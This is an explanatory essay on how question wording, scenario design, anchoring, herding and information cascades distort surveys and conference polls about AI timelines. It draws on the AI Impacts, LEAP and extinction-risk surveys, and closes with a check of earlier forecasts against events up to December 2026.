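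Grace and colleagues found that the wording shifted answers in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, but they don't know which format is more accurate. One plausible cause is that people who doubt the milestone will ever arrive answer the two formats differently. Suppose a researcher gives it a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 45% within 50. The curve fitted to those answers won't reach 50% until more than 50 years from now, although the researcher never had to name such a distant date. If the same researcher is asked how many years it will take for the chance to reach 50%, "30 years" may seem long enough.

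The numbers printed on the form could also affect the answers. **Anchoring** is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. A form that mentions 50 years may make that seem like a normal time to wait.

This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A reader who compared a fixed-years poll from one year with a fixed-probabilities poll from the next could mistake the effect of the wording for a large change of opinion. Wording alone doesn't explain the 2023 shift, because even the format that produced later forecasts gave 34 years, less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

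LEAP reported its date for artificial general intelligence as years for probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, which looks more like the format that gives earlier dates. So LEAP's 2050 and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 come from different question formats as well as different definitions.

### Percentages or odds

The biggest effect of wording comes from a question about human extinction. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed the public, and Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States.

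According to the institute's report on the tournament, the survey covered 912 graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

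Neither median reliably shows what these people believed. People mostly use percentages in everyday life for things that might well happen, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% without meaning anything so precise. The examples may have corrected this by showing what a tiny probability looks like, or they may have pushed the answers too low. The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the results how much each change affected the answers.

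Asked for percentages, the tournament's experts gave a median of 6% and its superforecasters 1%. The wording may sway them less than it sways the public, because experts often have settled views and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would still divide their answers by 750. Ezra Karger, of the institute, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

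Wording can matter for larger probabilities too. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers several differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. This is a much smaller effect, but it determines whether a headline about "most AI researchers" is accurate.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers asked their panel about the general level of AI progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues wrote three scenarios that together describe software, research, the arts, customer service, cars and robots. The table gives a selection.

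| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances that improve on existing technology | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
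| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The panel members then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for reality. The organisers plan to settle the question by asking the panel in December 2030.

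On average, the experts' answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. In their report of 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues described the first two figures as the chances of a rapid and a slow scenario. But the experts had predicted how votes would be divided among the scenarios, not how likely each scenario was.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem that month in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard compared it to an election. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning isn't necessarily 55%. It could be 70% or 90%, depending on how sure the forecaster is about the vote.

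### What a predicted share says about a probability

A **panel-share question** is about what percentage of a panel will later hold a view. To answer one well, people have to combine their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 80% of the panel will recognise it and choose "rapid". If it doesn't, 15% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway, because some people are easily impressed. The expected share is:

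0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

This expert should answer 21.5% despite thinking that rapid progress has only a 10% chance. In general, the expected share is:

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share expected to choose it if it doesn't. To get the probability from the share, rearrange the formula:

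p = (s − b) / (a − b)

The next table shows what an answer of 23% would mean for experts with different opinions of the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

In the first row, the answer equals the probability because that expert expects the whole panel to agree on what happened and to be right. LEAP's organisers didn't ask what panel members expected of one another, so nobody can convert the published 23% into a probability.

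The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the organisers score answers by squared error, the expert in the worked example should give the average share, 21.5%. If they score by absolute error, the same expert should give the median share, 15%, because that result has a 90% chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal says LEAP uses squared error, but doubts that many people worked any of this out in the middle of a long survey.

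A footnote in the original report gave a third version of the question. It described people as giving the probability that panel members would choose each scenario, which titotal took to mean the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice. The answer to this version is different again. Someone might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. They should then give a 36% chance that the panel picks "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%).

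If the report mixed up these versions, respondents probably did too. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, one of the forecasters who took part, had told Bouchard that the figures were probabilities, but later admitted that he had misunderstood the question. The organisers had already dropped another question, about AI tutoring in schools, because so many people had misread it.

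A later survey gives a rough idea of how LEAP's experts might have answered a question about probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues showed similar scenarios to economists and other groups and asked for the probability of each. On average, economists gave rapid progress 14.0% and slow progress 38.6%, while superforecasters gave 12.6% and 45.0%. Both figures for rapid progress are well below LEAP's 23%, as you would expect from the worked example. But the economists weren't the same people as LEAP's experts and answered months later, so the wording may account for only part of the difference.

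### The defence and the correction

Murphy replied to Bouchard on the forum, speaking for himself, not the institute. He immediately accepted the criticism that the report sometimes failed to say that panel members had predicted which scenario would be the *best match*. This matters because someone who expects no progress at all would still have to choose "slow", so a vote for "slow" doesn't mean the voter expects that scenario to come true.

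At first, though, Murphy defended calling the figures probabilities. He argued that the organisers were relying on the wisdom of crowds to settle a question with no objective answer, an approach with some support in earlier research. In discussions with titotal, he and Karger gave several reasons for asking about the panel, the most important being that it allowed forecasts to be scored. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but the organisers can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Without something to count, a forecaster has no financial reason to think hard. The problem is worse for distant risks, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

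Karger also argued that asking members to predict the panel's answers can get useful information even from a stubborn member, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict accurately what everyone else will say. titotal replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. A person who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think the panel will answer at random.

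The organisers then changed the report. Bouchard noted that by 2 December 2025 it described the 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario. The organisers made the same change in their forum post announcing the results.

This correction fixed the description, but the answers remain ambiguous because some people presumably predicted votes while others gave probabilities, and nobody knows how many did each. The error affected one of 18 questions, and titotal agreed with Karger that it didn't overturn the report's main findings. But few of the other questions dealt with AI progress as a whole, so this one was especially likely to be quoted.

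### Whether "slow" was too fast

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios because even the slow one assumes marked progress, including household robots and AI that can do a day's freelance programming about half the time. She put the chance of AI reaching that level by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. If the lowest option describes so much progress, respondents may take it as the least they can reasonably expect and raise their other answers.

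Her best evidence concerned robots. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and an optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley expected one around 2035. These forecasts aren't exactly comparable to the slow scenario, whose robot needs occasional help and works only in some homes. The programming part soon began to look plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert about three hours.

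Murphy answered that some panel members had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. He also said the question wasn't meant to cover every possibility. More scenarios would have made the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. Other LEAP questions, including the one using the Technological Richter Scale, let people predict very little change.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute that year, defended the question. He argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario much more than 28% if they had thought it required a great deal of progress. But he agreed that the organisers could have offered an option for progress that fell short of all three scenarios.

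Bouchard's reply to Tereick applies to any poll with a single wording. If 95% had gone to "slow", a defender could have said respondents had seen past the wording. Since only 28% went to it, a defender can say respondents didn't find the scenario demanding. An argument that works equally well for opposite results can't show that the wording had no effect. She compared the poll to a drug trial without a control group.

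She is right that the published answers can't rule out an effect, but they can't show one either. Some respondents may have expected fast progress before they read the scenarios. Only a second group given a lower bottom option could have shown how large any effect was.

### When a poll used only one wording

Most polls don't try a different wording on a second group, so readers have to judge how much the wording might have affected the answers. The questionnaire is a better place to start than the summary. For example, readers could tell from LEAP's question, but not from its main text, that the answers were shares of a panel.

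An experiment on a similar question can then give a rough idea of how much the wording matters. Suppose a poll in 2026 asked for the year when a milestone becomes 50% likely, and the median was 2036, ten years away. In the AI Impacts survey, the fixed-years format doubled the wait. If the same held here, that format would have given about 2046. The doubling comes from one milestone in one survey, so it doesn't justify replacing 2036 with 2046, but a plan that works only if 2036 is right needs better evidence.

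Differences between groups' answers to the same question are usually more reliable than the answers themselves. If experts give a date seven years earlier than the public does, wording that makes both groups' dates too late may not change the seven-year gap. It does change the gap when it affects one group more than the other, as it might if experts know what a technical term means and the public has to guess.

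Very small probabilities need the most caution. Given the extinction experiment, it would be unwise to base a decision on whether the public answered 1% or 5% to such a question.

### What organisers can do

The best remedy is to split the sample at random, giving each group a different wording and changing only one thing between versions. The AI Impacts team, for example, could use four groups, asking two about "tasks" and two about "occupations", and giving one group in each pair the warm-up questions about particular jobs. That would show how much of the 69-year gap came from the choice of term and how much from the warm-up questions.

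Splitting has a cost, because smaller groups give noisier results. If two groups of size n answer and about half of each choose some option, chance alone will produce a difference of up to about this much, 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

With 100 people in each group, that is 14 percentage points, and with 25 it is 28. Splitting LEAP's 339 experts into two groups would make it about 11 points, so the comparison could detect a large effect but not a small one.

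When a question offers scenarios, Bouchard suggests making the lowest one a future in which AI hardly improves. A "none of these" option would also let sceptics reject every scenario. But adding an option can itself affect the results, because people without firm views may spread their answers over the options listed, so it makes sense to show the extra option to only half the sample at first.

titotal's proposal is to ask for probabilities directly and keep the panel for scoring. People would first give their own chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance that each would be the panel's most common choice, or estimate how many members would agree with them if progress really were rapid. The first answer shows what they believe about AI, and the others give the organisers something to score. LEAP already includes some questions that nobody will score, so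 a direct question would fit in.

LEAP came closer to this in 2026, when it asked for the probability that a majority of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. A vote can settle that question, but the answer still combines a belief about the technology with a belief about the panel. Someone certain that the technology will arrive might expect the panel to argue about the definition for years.

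Giving two groups different wordings is harder on a public pin board, where everyone can see every question. At a conference like The Curve, organisers could instead hand out cards at registration, half asking where AI will rank by 2040 and half asking where it will rank eventually. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much the votes for level 10 depended on the question having no deadline.

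## Work out why the answers cluster

Mowshowitz noticed clustering on the date boards at The Curve. This could mean that many people gave one milestone nearly the same year, or that different milestones landed within a few years of each other. The two patterns need separate explanations. Ten people who all expect AI to write most code by 2028 agree about code but may disagree about everything else. If one person expects AI to write most code, do remote work and make a Nobel-worthy discovery all between 2029 and 2031, that person probably thinks the milestones are connected, though others may disagree.

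### Why people give one milestone the same date

People may agree on a date because they have all seen the same good evidence. Other causes can make answers cluster just as tightly, but they leave different traces.

| Cause | Trace in the answers |
|---|---|
| Good shared evidence | Groups that never met give similar dates, and they all move when the evidence changes |
| A shared scenario | People describe the same chain of events, and their dates for several milestones shift together |
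| Copying visible answers | Later pins are closer together than earlier ones, and private answers are more spread out |
| A seed answer | Pins gather near the seed, and a group that saw a different seed gathers elsewhere |
| Rounding | Pins pile up at 2030 and 2035, with few at 2029 or 2031 |
| A scale that ends | Pins pile up in the last position, and spread out if the organisers add more positions |

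Several of these can affect the same board, and a guest list of like-minded people tightens the column further.

Answers can also cluster when there is no board to look at. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a LEAP survey from late 2025. In one question, respondents forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median member of the public gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2031, the median expert by the end of 2032 and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033.

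Forecasters can agree on a number for different reasons. In the same survey, forecasters with similar views of AI's impact explained them very differently. Some attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring. If the bubble burst, the second group would have more reason than the first to change its forecasts.

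### A scenario that everyone knows

Nathan Lambert was most struck by how many people at The Curve were working from the same story. *Thoughts on The Curve*, his account of the weekend in his newsletter Interconnects, describes the sequence in *AI 2027*, in which AI automates research engineers, later automates AI research altogether, and then perhaps sets off runaway progress. This was becoming the standard frame for debates about AI. Lambert was glad that people were taking the long term seriously, but saw a risk in so many of them treating the sequence as certain and debating only the dates.

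A well-known scenario gives people a list of milestones and an order for them. This one also has a year in its title, which could anchor their answers. Organisers may then build the scenario into their questions. The question about research taste, as Mowshowitz reported it, assumed that AI had already automated AI research, so someone who doubted this would ever happen had no obvious way to answer.

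The best way to detect a shared scenario is to ask people for their reasons. If nine out of ten describe the same chain of events, their dates should count as closer to one argument than nine. That argument may be right, but if one of its steps fails, all nine dates will be wrong.

### Moving halfway to a visible pin

Suppose attendees' private dates for a milestone average 2033, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average) of 4 years. The first pin on the board is at 2029, and everyone moves halfway from their own date towards it. Someone who privately thinks 2041 pins 2035, and someone who thinks 2033 pins 2031. The pinned dates average 2031, with a standard deviation of 2 years.

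If people move a fraction w of the way towards a visible year, the general formulas are:

average on the board = (1 − w) × private average + w × visible year

standard deviation on the board = (1 − w) × private standard deviation

In the example, the average is two years too early and the group looks twice as united as it is. A reader can't tell this from the pins, because the board would look the same if people had agreed that closely without copying.

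People might instead move towards the average of everyone's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see that average. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student alone in a cubicle, and asked for estimates of six facts, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. The researchers paid students for accuracy, so the students gained nothing by agreeing with each other.

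When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the group's overall estimate hardly became more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Counting outwards from the middle, you had to include about one more estimate on each side to enclose it than in groups without feedback.

Lorenz and colleagues use an exact relationship that helps explain this:

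average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the answers

Suppose a milestone will arrive in 2035, and three people predict 2027, 2031 and 2035. Their average prediction is 2031, which has a squared error of 16. The variance of their predictions is 10.7, so the individuals' average squared error is 16 + 10.7 = 26.7. If they all move halfway to the average, they predict 2029, 2031 and 2033. The variance falls to 2.7 and the individuals' average squared error to 18.7, but the average prediction is still 2031, with a squared error of 16. Copying has made the individuals more accurate on average without improving the group's prediction, and the range of predictions no longer includes 2035.

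The experiment left out authority, persuasion and peer pressure, which could make people copy each other more at a conference. But few students know Swiss crime figures, and Lorenz and colleagues found less harm on easier questions and among more confident people. Researchers who have argued about AI timelines for years may be harder to sway.

Later work suggests that influence can also help. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarises an online experiment in which group estimates improved when influence was spread evenly and got worse when it was centralised. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that neither arrangement was always better. Centralised influence tended to help when a few people's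 first estimates were wildly high, because it could stop those errors from dominating the average. Evenly spread influence worked better when there were no such extreme estimates.

Forecasts of AI milestones often have a long tail, since some people answer 2100 or later. Talking to others might therefore improve a group's average date, but it would probably improve the median less, because extreme answers barely move it.

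### A fake first vote

Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral ran a much larger experiment on seed answers, using comments on a Reddit-like news site. MIT News reports that it covered 101,281 comments over five months. According to Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian site about the press, the researchers gave 4,049 comments a fake up-vote as soon as they appeared and 1,942 a fake down-vote, and left a control group alone.

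Comments given a fake up-vote were 32% more likely to get an up-vote from the next person who saw them, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting an unfair score.

The fake votes might have raised scores by attracting people who already liked the comments, rather than by changing anyone's mind. To check, the researchers followed the same users across many comments. They found little evidence that the fake votes brought in a different kind of voter, and concluded that changes of opinion explained at least part of the effect (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

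At The Curve, the board of hopes and fears was most like the experiment, because people could see how many +1s an entry had before adding their own. Nobody could vote an entry down, so readers couldn't directly correct an early lead. The ranking board was less like the experiment because its starter pins were at three different levels, and the one at 8 attracted nobody.

The 25% figure shouldn't be applied directly to either board. The researchers found herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT, and they don't know why. Predicting a date also differs from liking a comment, which is a matter of taste, because the date can turn out to be wrong.

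### How a cascade starts

Everyone in a group can end up copying others, even if they care only about being right. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B.

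The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person works out what that tip must have been. It cancels out her own tip for B, which leaves only the 51%, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after him. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips, taken together, make it almost certain that B is better.

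This is an **information cascade**, in which people do best to make the same choice whatever their private information, so their choices give others no new information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculated how quickly cascades start and how often they settle on the wrong answer.

To apply their model to a pin board, suppose people can choose only 9 or 10, have no reason in advance to favour either, and each have a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. The first person follows her hunch and pins 10. If the second person's hunch is 9, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also pins 10. The third person knows that the first pin reflects a hunch for 10 and that the second probably does too. Together the two pins outweigh her own hunch, so she pins 10 even if her hunch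 is 9, and so does everyone after her.

If p is the chance that each hunch is right, the probability that the cascade settles on the right answer is:

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

With p at 60%, this is about 63%, so the crowd does barely better than one person. If 41 people voted secretly, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Cascades also start quickly, with a more than 99.9% chance that one has begun after ten people.

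Real boards differ from this model. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that cascades usually need a small set of choices. When people can choose any point on a continuous range, even a weak hunch can shift their answer a little, so every answer reveals something about the person's own view. A date board is therefore less likely to produce a full cascade than a ranking board on which nearly everyone chooses between two levels. Letting people place pins between levels, as at The Curve, also makes a cascade less likely.

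Rewards can also make answers cluster. The options in Banerjee's formal model are continuous, but only the exact answer earns a reward, so people still copy earlier choices. A contest with a single prize for naming the right year could have the same effect. A score that falls gradually as the error grows would give people more reason to use their own information.

A pin board may be worse than the model in one way. The third person in the model knows who chose before her and in what order, but someone who reaches a board late on Sunday sees only a thick column of pins. They may count it as 30 separate opinions when most people copied the first three.

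A small piece of public news can also end a cascade, because the cascade rests on the information of a few early people. If a modest announcement moves a tight cluster of answers by several years, the cluster may not have had much evidence behind it.

### Round years and the ends of the scale

Many people who pin 2030 mean "around 2030". If they round to the nearest multiple of five, their actual estimates could be anywhere from 2028 to 2032, so people could disagree even if everyone pins 2030.

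Rounding also makes changes of opinion look larger or smaller than they are. If the true median moves from 2029 to 2032, the rounded median stays at 2030. If it moves one more year, to 2033, the rounded median jumps to 2035.

Medians are often round numbers for this reason. In the Zurich experiment, the medians of the students' first estimates for the six questions were 130 (the true answer was 184), 300 (734), 10,000 (10,067), 170 (198), 250 (639) and 4,000 (9,272).

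If answers to a 2025 poll cluster at 2030, people may have rounded either the year or the wait, since 2030 was also five years away. Repeating the poll a year later can show which they did. People who round the year will still say 2030, while people who round the wait to five years will say 2031.

Answers can also cluster at the end of a scale because the scale stops there. If a board's last column is "2040 or later", someone who expects a milestone in 2041 pins in the same column as someone who expects it in 2200. On the ranking board, a few people pinned beyond 10, which suggests that the scale was too short for some attendees. Others with the same view may have pinned 10 instead.

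Answers to date questions can also cluster because forecasters can't choose a date in the past. In LEAP's question about tiny companies, the median forecaster in each of the three groups gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. The survey closed in December 2025, so there were few earlier years to choose from. This match is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than the groups' similar dates for a 50% chance.

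### How many independent answers 40 pins are worth

Copying and shared scenarios make people's errors similar, so each new answer adds less information. The **effective sample size** is the number of independent answers that would carry as much information as the correlated answers collected. If there are n answers, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

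When r is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict anyone else's. Everyone makes the same error when r is 1, so the whole board gives you no more information than one answer.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each answer has variance s² and the errors are independent, the average of n answers has variance s²/n. Correlated errors cancel out less, so the variance becomes s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give the same variance.

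| Correlation between errors | 40 pins are worth | 400 pins are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Collecting more answers soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between answers. At a correlation of 0.3, even tens of thousands of answers would be worth only about 3.3 independent ones.

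Suppose 40 pins have a standard deviation of 3 years. If they are independent, the standard error of their average is 3/√40, or about half a year. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the standard error is about two years, including the shared error that doesn't show up in the spread of the pins.

Nobody can calculate r from a single board. If everyone's date is three years too early for the same reason, the whole column shifts three years earlier and its spread stays the same. Readers have to assume a value for r, so it makes sense to try several and see whether the conclusion holds.

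### Why different milestones fall close together

Some milestones include others. AI that can do all remote work can also do remote programming, so a consistent person will date remote work no earlier than remote programming. The two dates can still be far apart, unless the person expects the broader milestone soon. Someone who expects AI to do all remote work by 2030 has to fit programming, translation and bookkeeping into the few years before then.

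Forecast dates can also cluster because people expect automated AI research to bring the other milestones quickly. Someone with this view will put remote work and Nobel-worthy discoveries soon after automated research, whether that comes in 2028 or 2048. One way to test for this view is to ask the person to imagine that automated research arrives ten years later than they expect. If they hold it, their other dates should also become about ten years later.

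Lambert, for example, accepts the usual order of events without expecting them in quick succession. In October 2025, he thought AI could fully automate research engineers, who implement and test ideas, in three to seven years. He didn't expect it to fully automate AI researchers in the next five to ten years.

He thought tools might automate 80–90% of research engineering within one to three years, but that replacing engineers completely could take years longer, because AI would have to outperform a person who is using AI. Only complete replacement removes the human bottleneck that would otherwise limit runaway progress. He also expected computing costs and increasingly complicated systems to slow things down. A poll that counted doing most of an engineer's work and doing all of it as the same milestone would make his dates look much more tightly clustered than they are.

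Distant milestones may also land together because people can't tell far-off dates apart. In the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, describes an earlier attempt to forecast AI step by step. When he reached 2027, automation was starting to speed up further automation, and he became so uncertain that he deleted the last chapter. Someone that uncertain at a pin board might put every later milestone at the same vague year. If that explains a cluster, you would expect it to fall on round years, and the people in it to give very wide ranges if asked.

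A group's forecast can also look gradual when its members expect sudden change. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) compares forecasts on Metaculus, where people expected rapid progress in AI but little change in the economy. Both sets of forecasts were fairly smooth over time. Cunningham points out that people might still expect dramatic effects but be unsure, or disagree, about the timing. Suppose three people each expect the economy to double in a single year, one in 2030, one in 2040 and one in 2050. Their average forecast rises in three modest steps over 20 years, which none of them expects.

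### Calculate the gap for each person

To find out whether people expect two milestones close together, you need each person's dates for both. Here are the answers of three imaginary people:

| Person | AI writes most code | AI does most remote work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 2026 | 2036 | 10 years |
| Elif | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Femi | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |
| Median | 2027 | 2032 | 1 year |

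The two median dates are five years apart, but the median gap is one year. A report based on the median dates would say the group expects a five-year wait, although nobody gave that answer and two of the three respondents expect one year.

The error can go the other way. Suppose the three pairs of dates are 2027 and 2031; 2031 and 2031; and 2032 and 2040. Both medians are 2031, which suggests that the milestones will arrive together, but the median gap within a pair is four years.

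Published medians can't show whether people expect milestones to cluster. Anonymous pin boards can't either, because nobody can match one person's pins across boards. It's better to publish each person's answers side by side, without names, or to ask directly how long after the first milestone the second will come.

### When agreement is good evidence

Forecasters can agree without herding if they draw on the same knowledge. Astronomers all give the same date for the next solar eclipse because they share a reliable theory. AI forecasters have no theory nearly as good, but they do share some evidence, which probably brings their dates together at least some of the time.

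It matters whether people have shared their reasons or only their conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 paper compares people who see only what others chose with people who also see the information behind those choices. In the example with 60% hunches, seeing only the choices leads to the right answer about 63% of the time, while a crowd that could see all the hunches would eventually settle on the right answer. People end up agreeing in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't show whether they shared their reasons.

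Conferences give people chances to share their reasons. At a dinner during The Curve, Lambert discussed his arguments with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research. They agreed on a lot about automation, though their timelines differed slightly. Greenblatt summarised Lambert's view as being that the difficulty of scaling up computing would offset the gains from better engineering tools, so progress would feel steady instead of exponential. Lambert thought this left out the growing complexity of AI systems. If two people's dates move closer after a conversation like that, the change deserves more weight than if one of them had just seen the other's pin.

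Agreement is also more convincing when people reach it from different starting points, as LEAP's three groups may have done. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier research, both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks.

### How to collect answers that reveal the cause

Organisers can start by asking for sealed answers before anyone sees a board. Banerjee shows that people who will choose one after another, but don't yet know their place in the order, might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Those few lose some useful information, but everyone after them gains several independent opinions. Sealed answers apply the same restriction to the whole group.

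The cards should carry random code numbers instead of names, and organisers should promise not to display individual answers. In the Zurich experiment, students who were going to see each other's estimates seem to have given less varied answers even in the first round, before they had seen any. Lorenz and colleagues suggest the students may have worried about giving answers too far from everyone else's.

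If people then write the same code beside their pins, organisers can measure how far the board moved them. Suppose someone writes 2037 on a card, sees pins centred on 2029, and pins 2033. That person has moved halfway towards the centre. The average fraction moved across everyone is an estimate of w, which a reader needs to work back from the board to people's private views.

Recording the order of arrival is even easier, since organisers can hand out a different colour of pin each half-day. If people are copying, the pins in later colours should be closer together. Small batches won't show this reliably, though. If private views follow a bell curve and the standard deviation halves between one batch of ten pins and the next, chance could just about explain the change. With twenty pins in each batch, the same change would be fairly clear evidence of a real difference. That difference could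 also arise because people who arrive on Sunday differ from those who came on Friday, or because they learned something from Saturday's talks.

Organisers can measure the effect of discussion by collecting a second sealed card afterwards, along with a sentence on what changed the person's mind. A comparison group should answer twice without the discussion, because people may revise their answers anyway. In the Delphi method, a similar and long-established way of questioning experts, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Both rounds are worth publishing, since the first shows how much people disagreed before they influenced one another.

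The order of speaking also matters in a live vote. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their 2021 literature survey that if the first person is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else may immediately follow. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some modern courts do something similar. A conference could ask the heads of AI labs to answer last.

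The best evidence of copying comes from comparing separate groups. The same survey describes an experiment with several independent online music markets, where people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. Songs that were popular in one market often weren't in another, so much of their success depended on who happened to come first.

A conference could do the same by putting identical boards in four rooms and assigning people to them at random. Suppose each board gets ten pins with a standard deviation of 2 years, but the boards' averages are 2028, 2030, 2034 and 2036. The variance of those averages is 13.3, while random differences between people would produce only about 0.4 (2²/10). The remaining 12.9 is variance that people in the same room share, which gives an estimate of r:

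r = 12.9 / (12.9 + 4) ≈ 0.76

With that correlation, the ten pins on each board give about as much information as 1.3 independent answers. Anyone who saw just one board would have thought the group agreed to within a few years.

Four boards give only a rough estimate, and comparing them can't reveal an influence that reached all the rooms. If everyone had read *AI 2027* before arriving, all four boards might show the same date even if nobody copied. Organisers could ask on the sealed card which forecasts people had read, then compare the dates given by those who had and hadn't read a particular one. A difference wouldn't prove that the reading caused it, since people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to read about it.

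## Check the forecasts against what has happened by December 2026

By December 2026, enough has happened to grade some forecasts from the previous few years. AI writes nearly all the code at one leading company and has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but in recent tests it still failed at most freelance projects. A grade means little without the milestone's definition, because the same event can satisfy one definition and not another.

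### AI writing 90% of code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. In a review of the year's predictions, jessicata graded this one "false in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines of code isn't a relevant measure.

Commenters disagreed about whether to count all lines of code or only those that big technology companies merge. One also doubted that applying the forecast to Anthropic alone was generous to Amodei. AI's share of code might be highest at companies that write routine software and lower at companies that create something new, although Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product.

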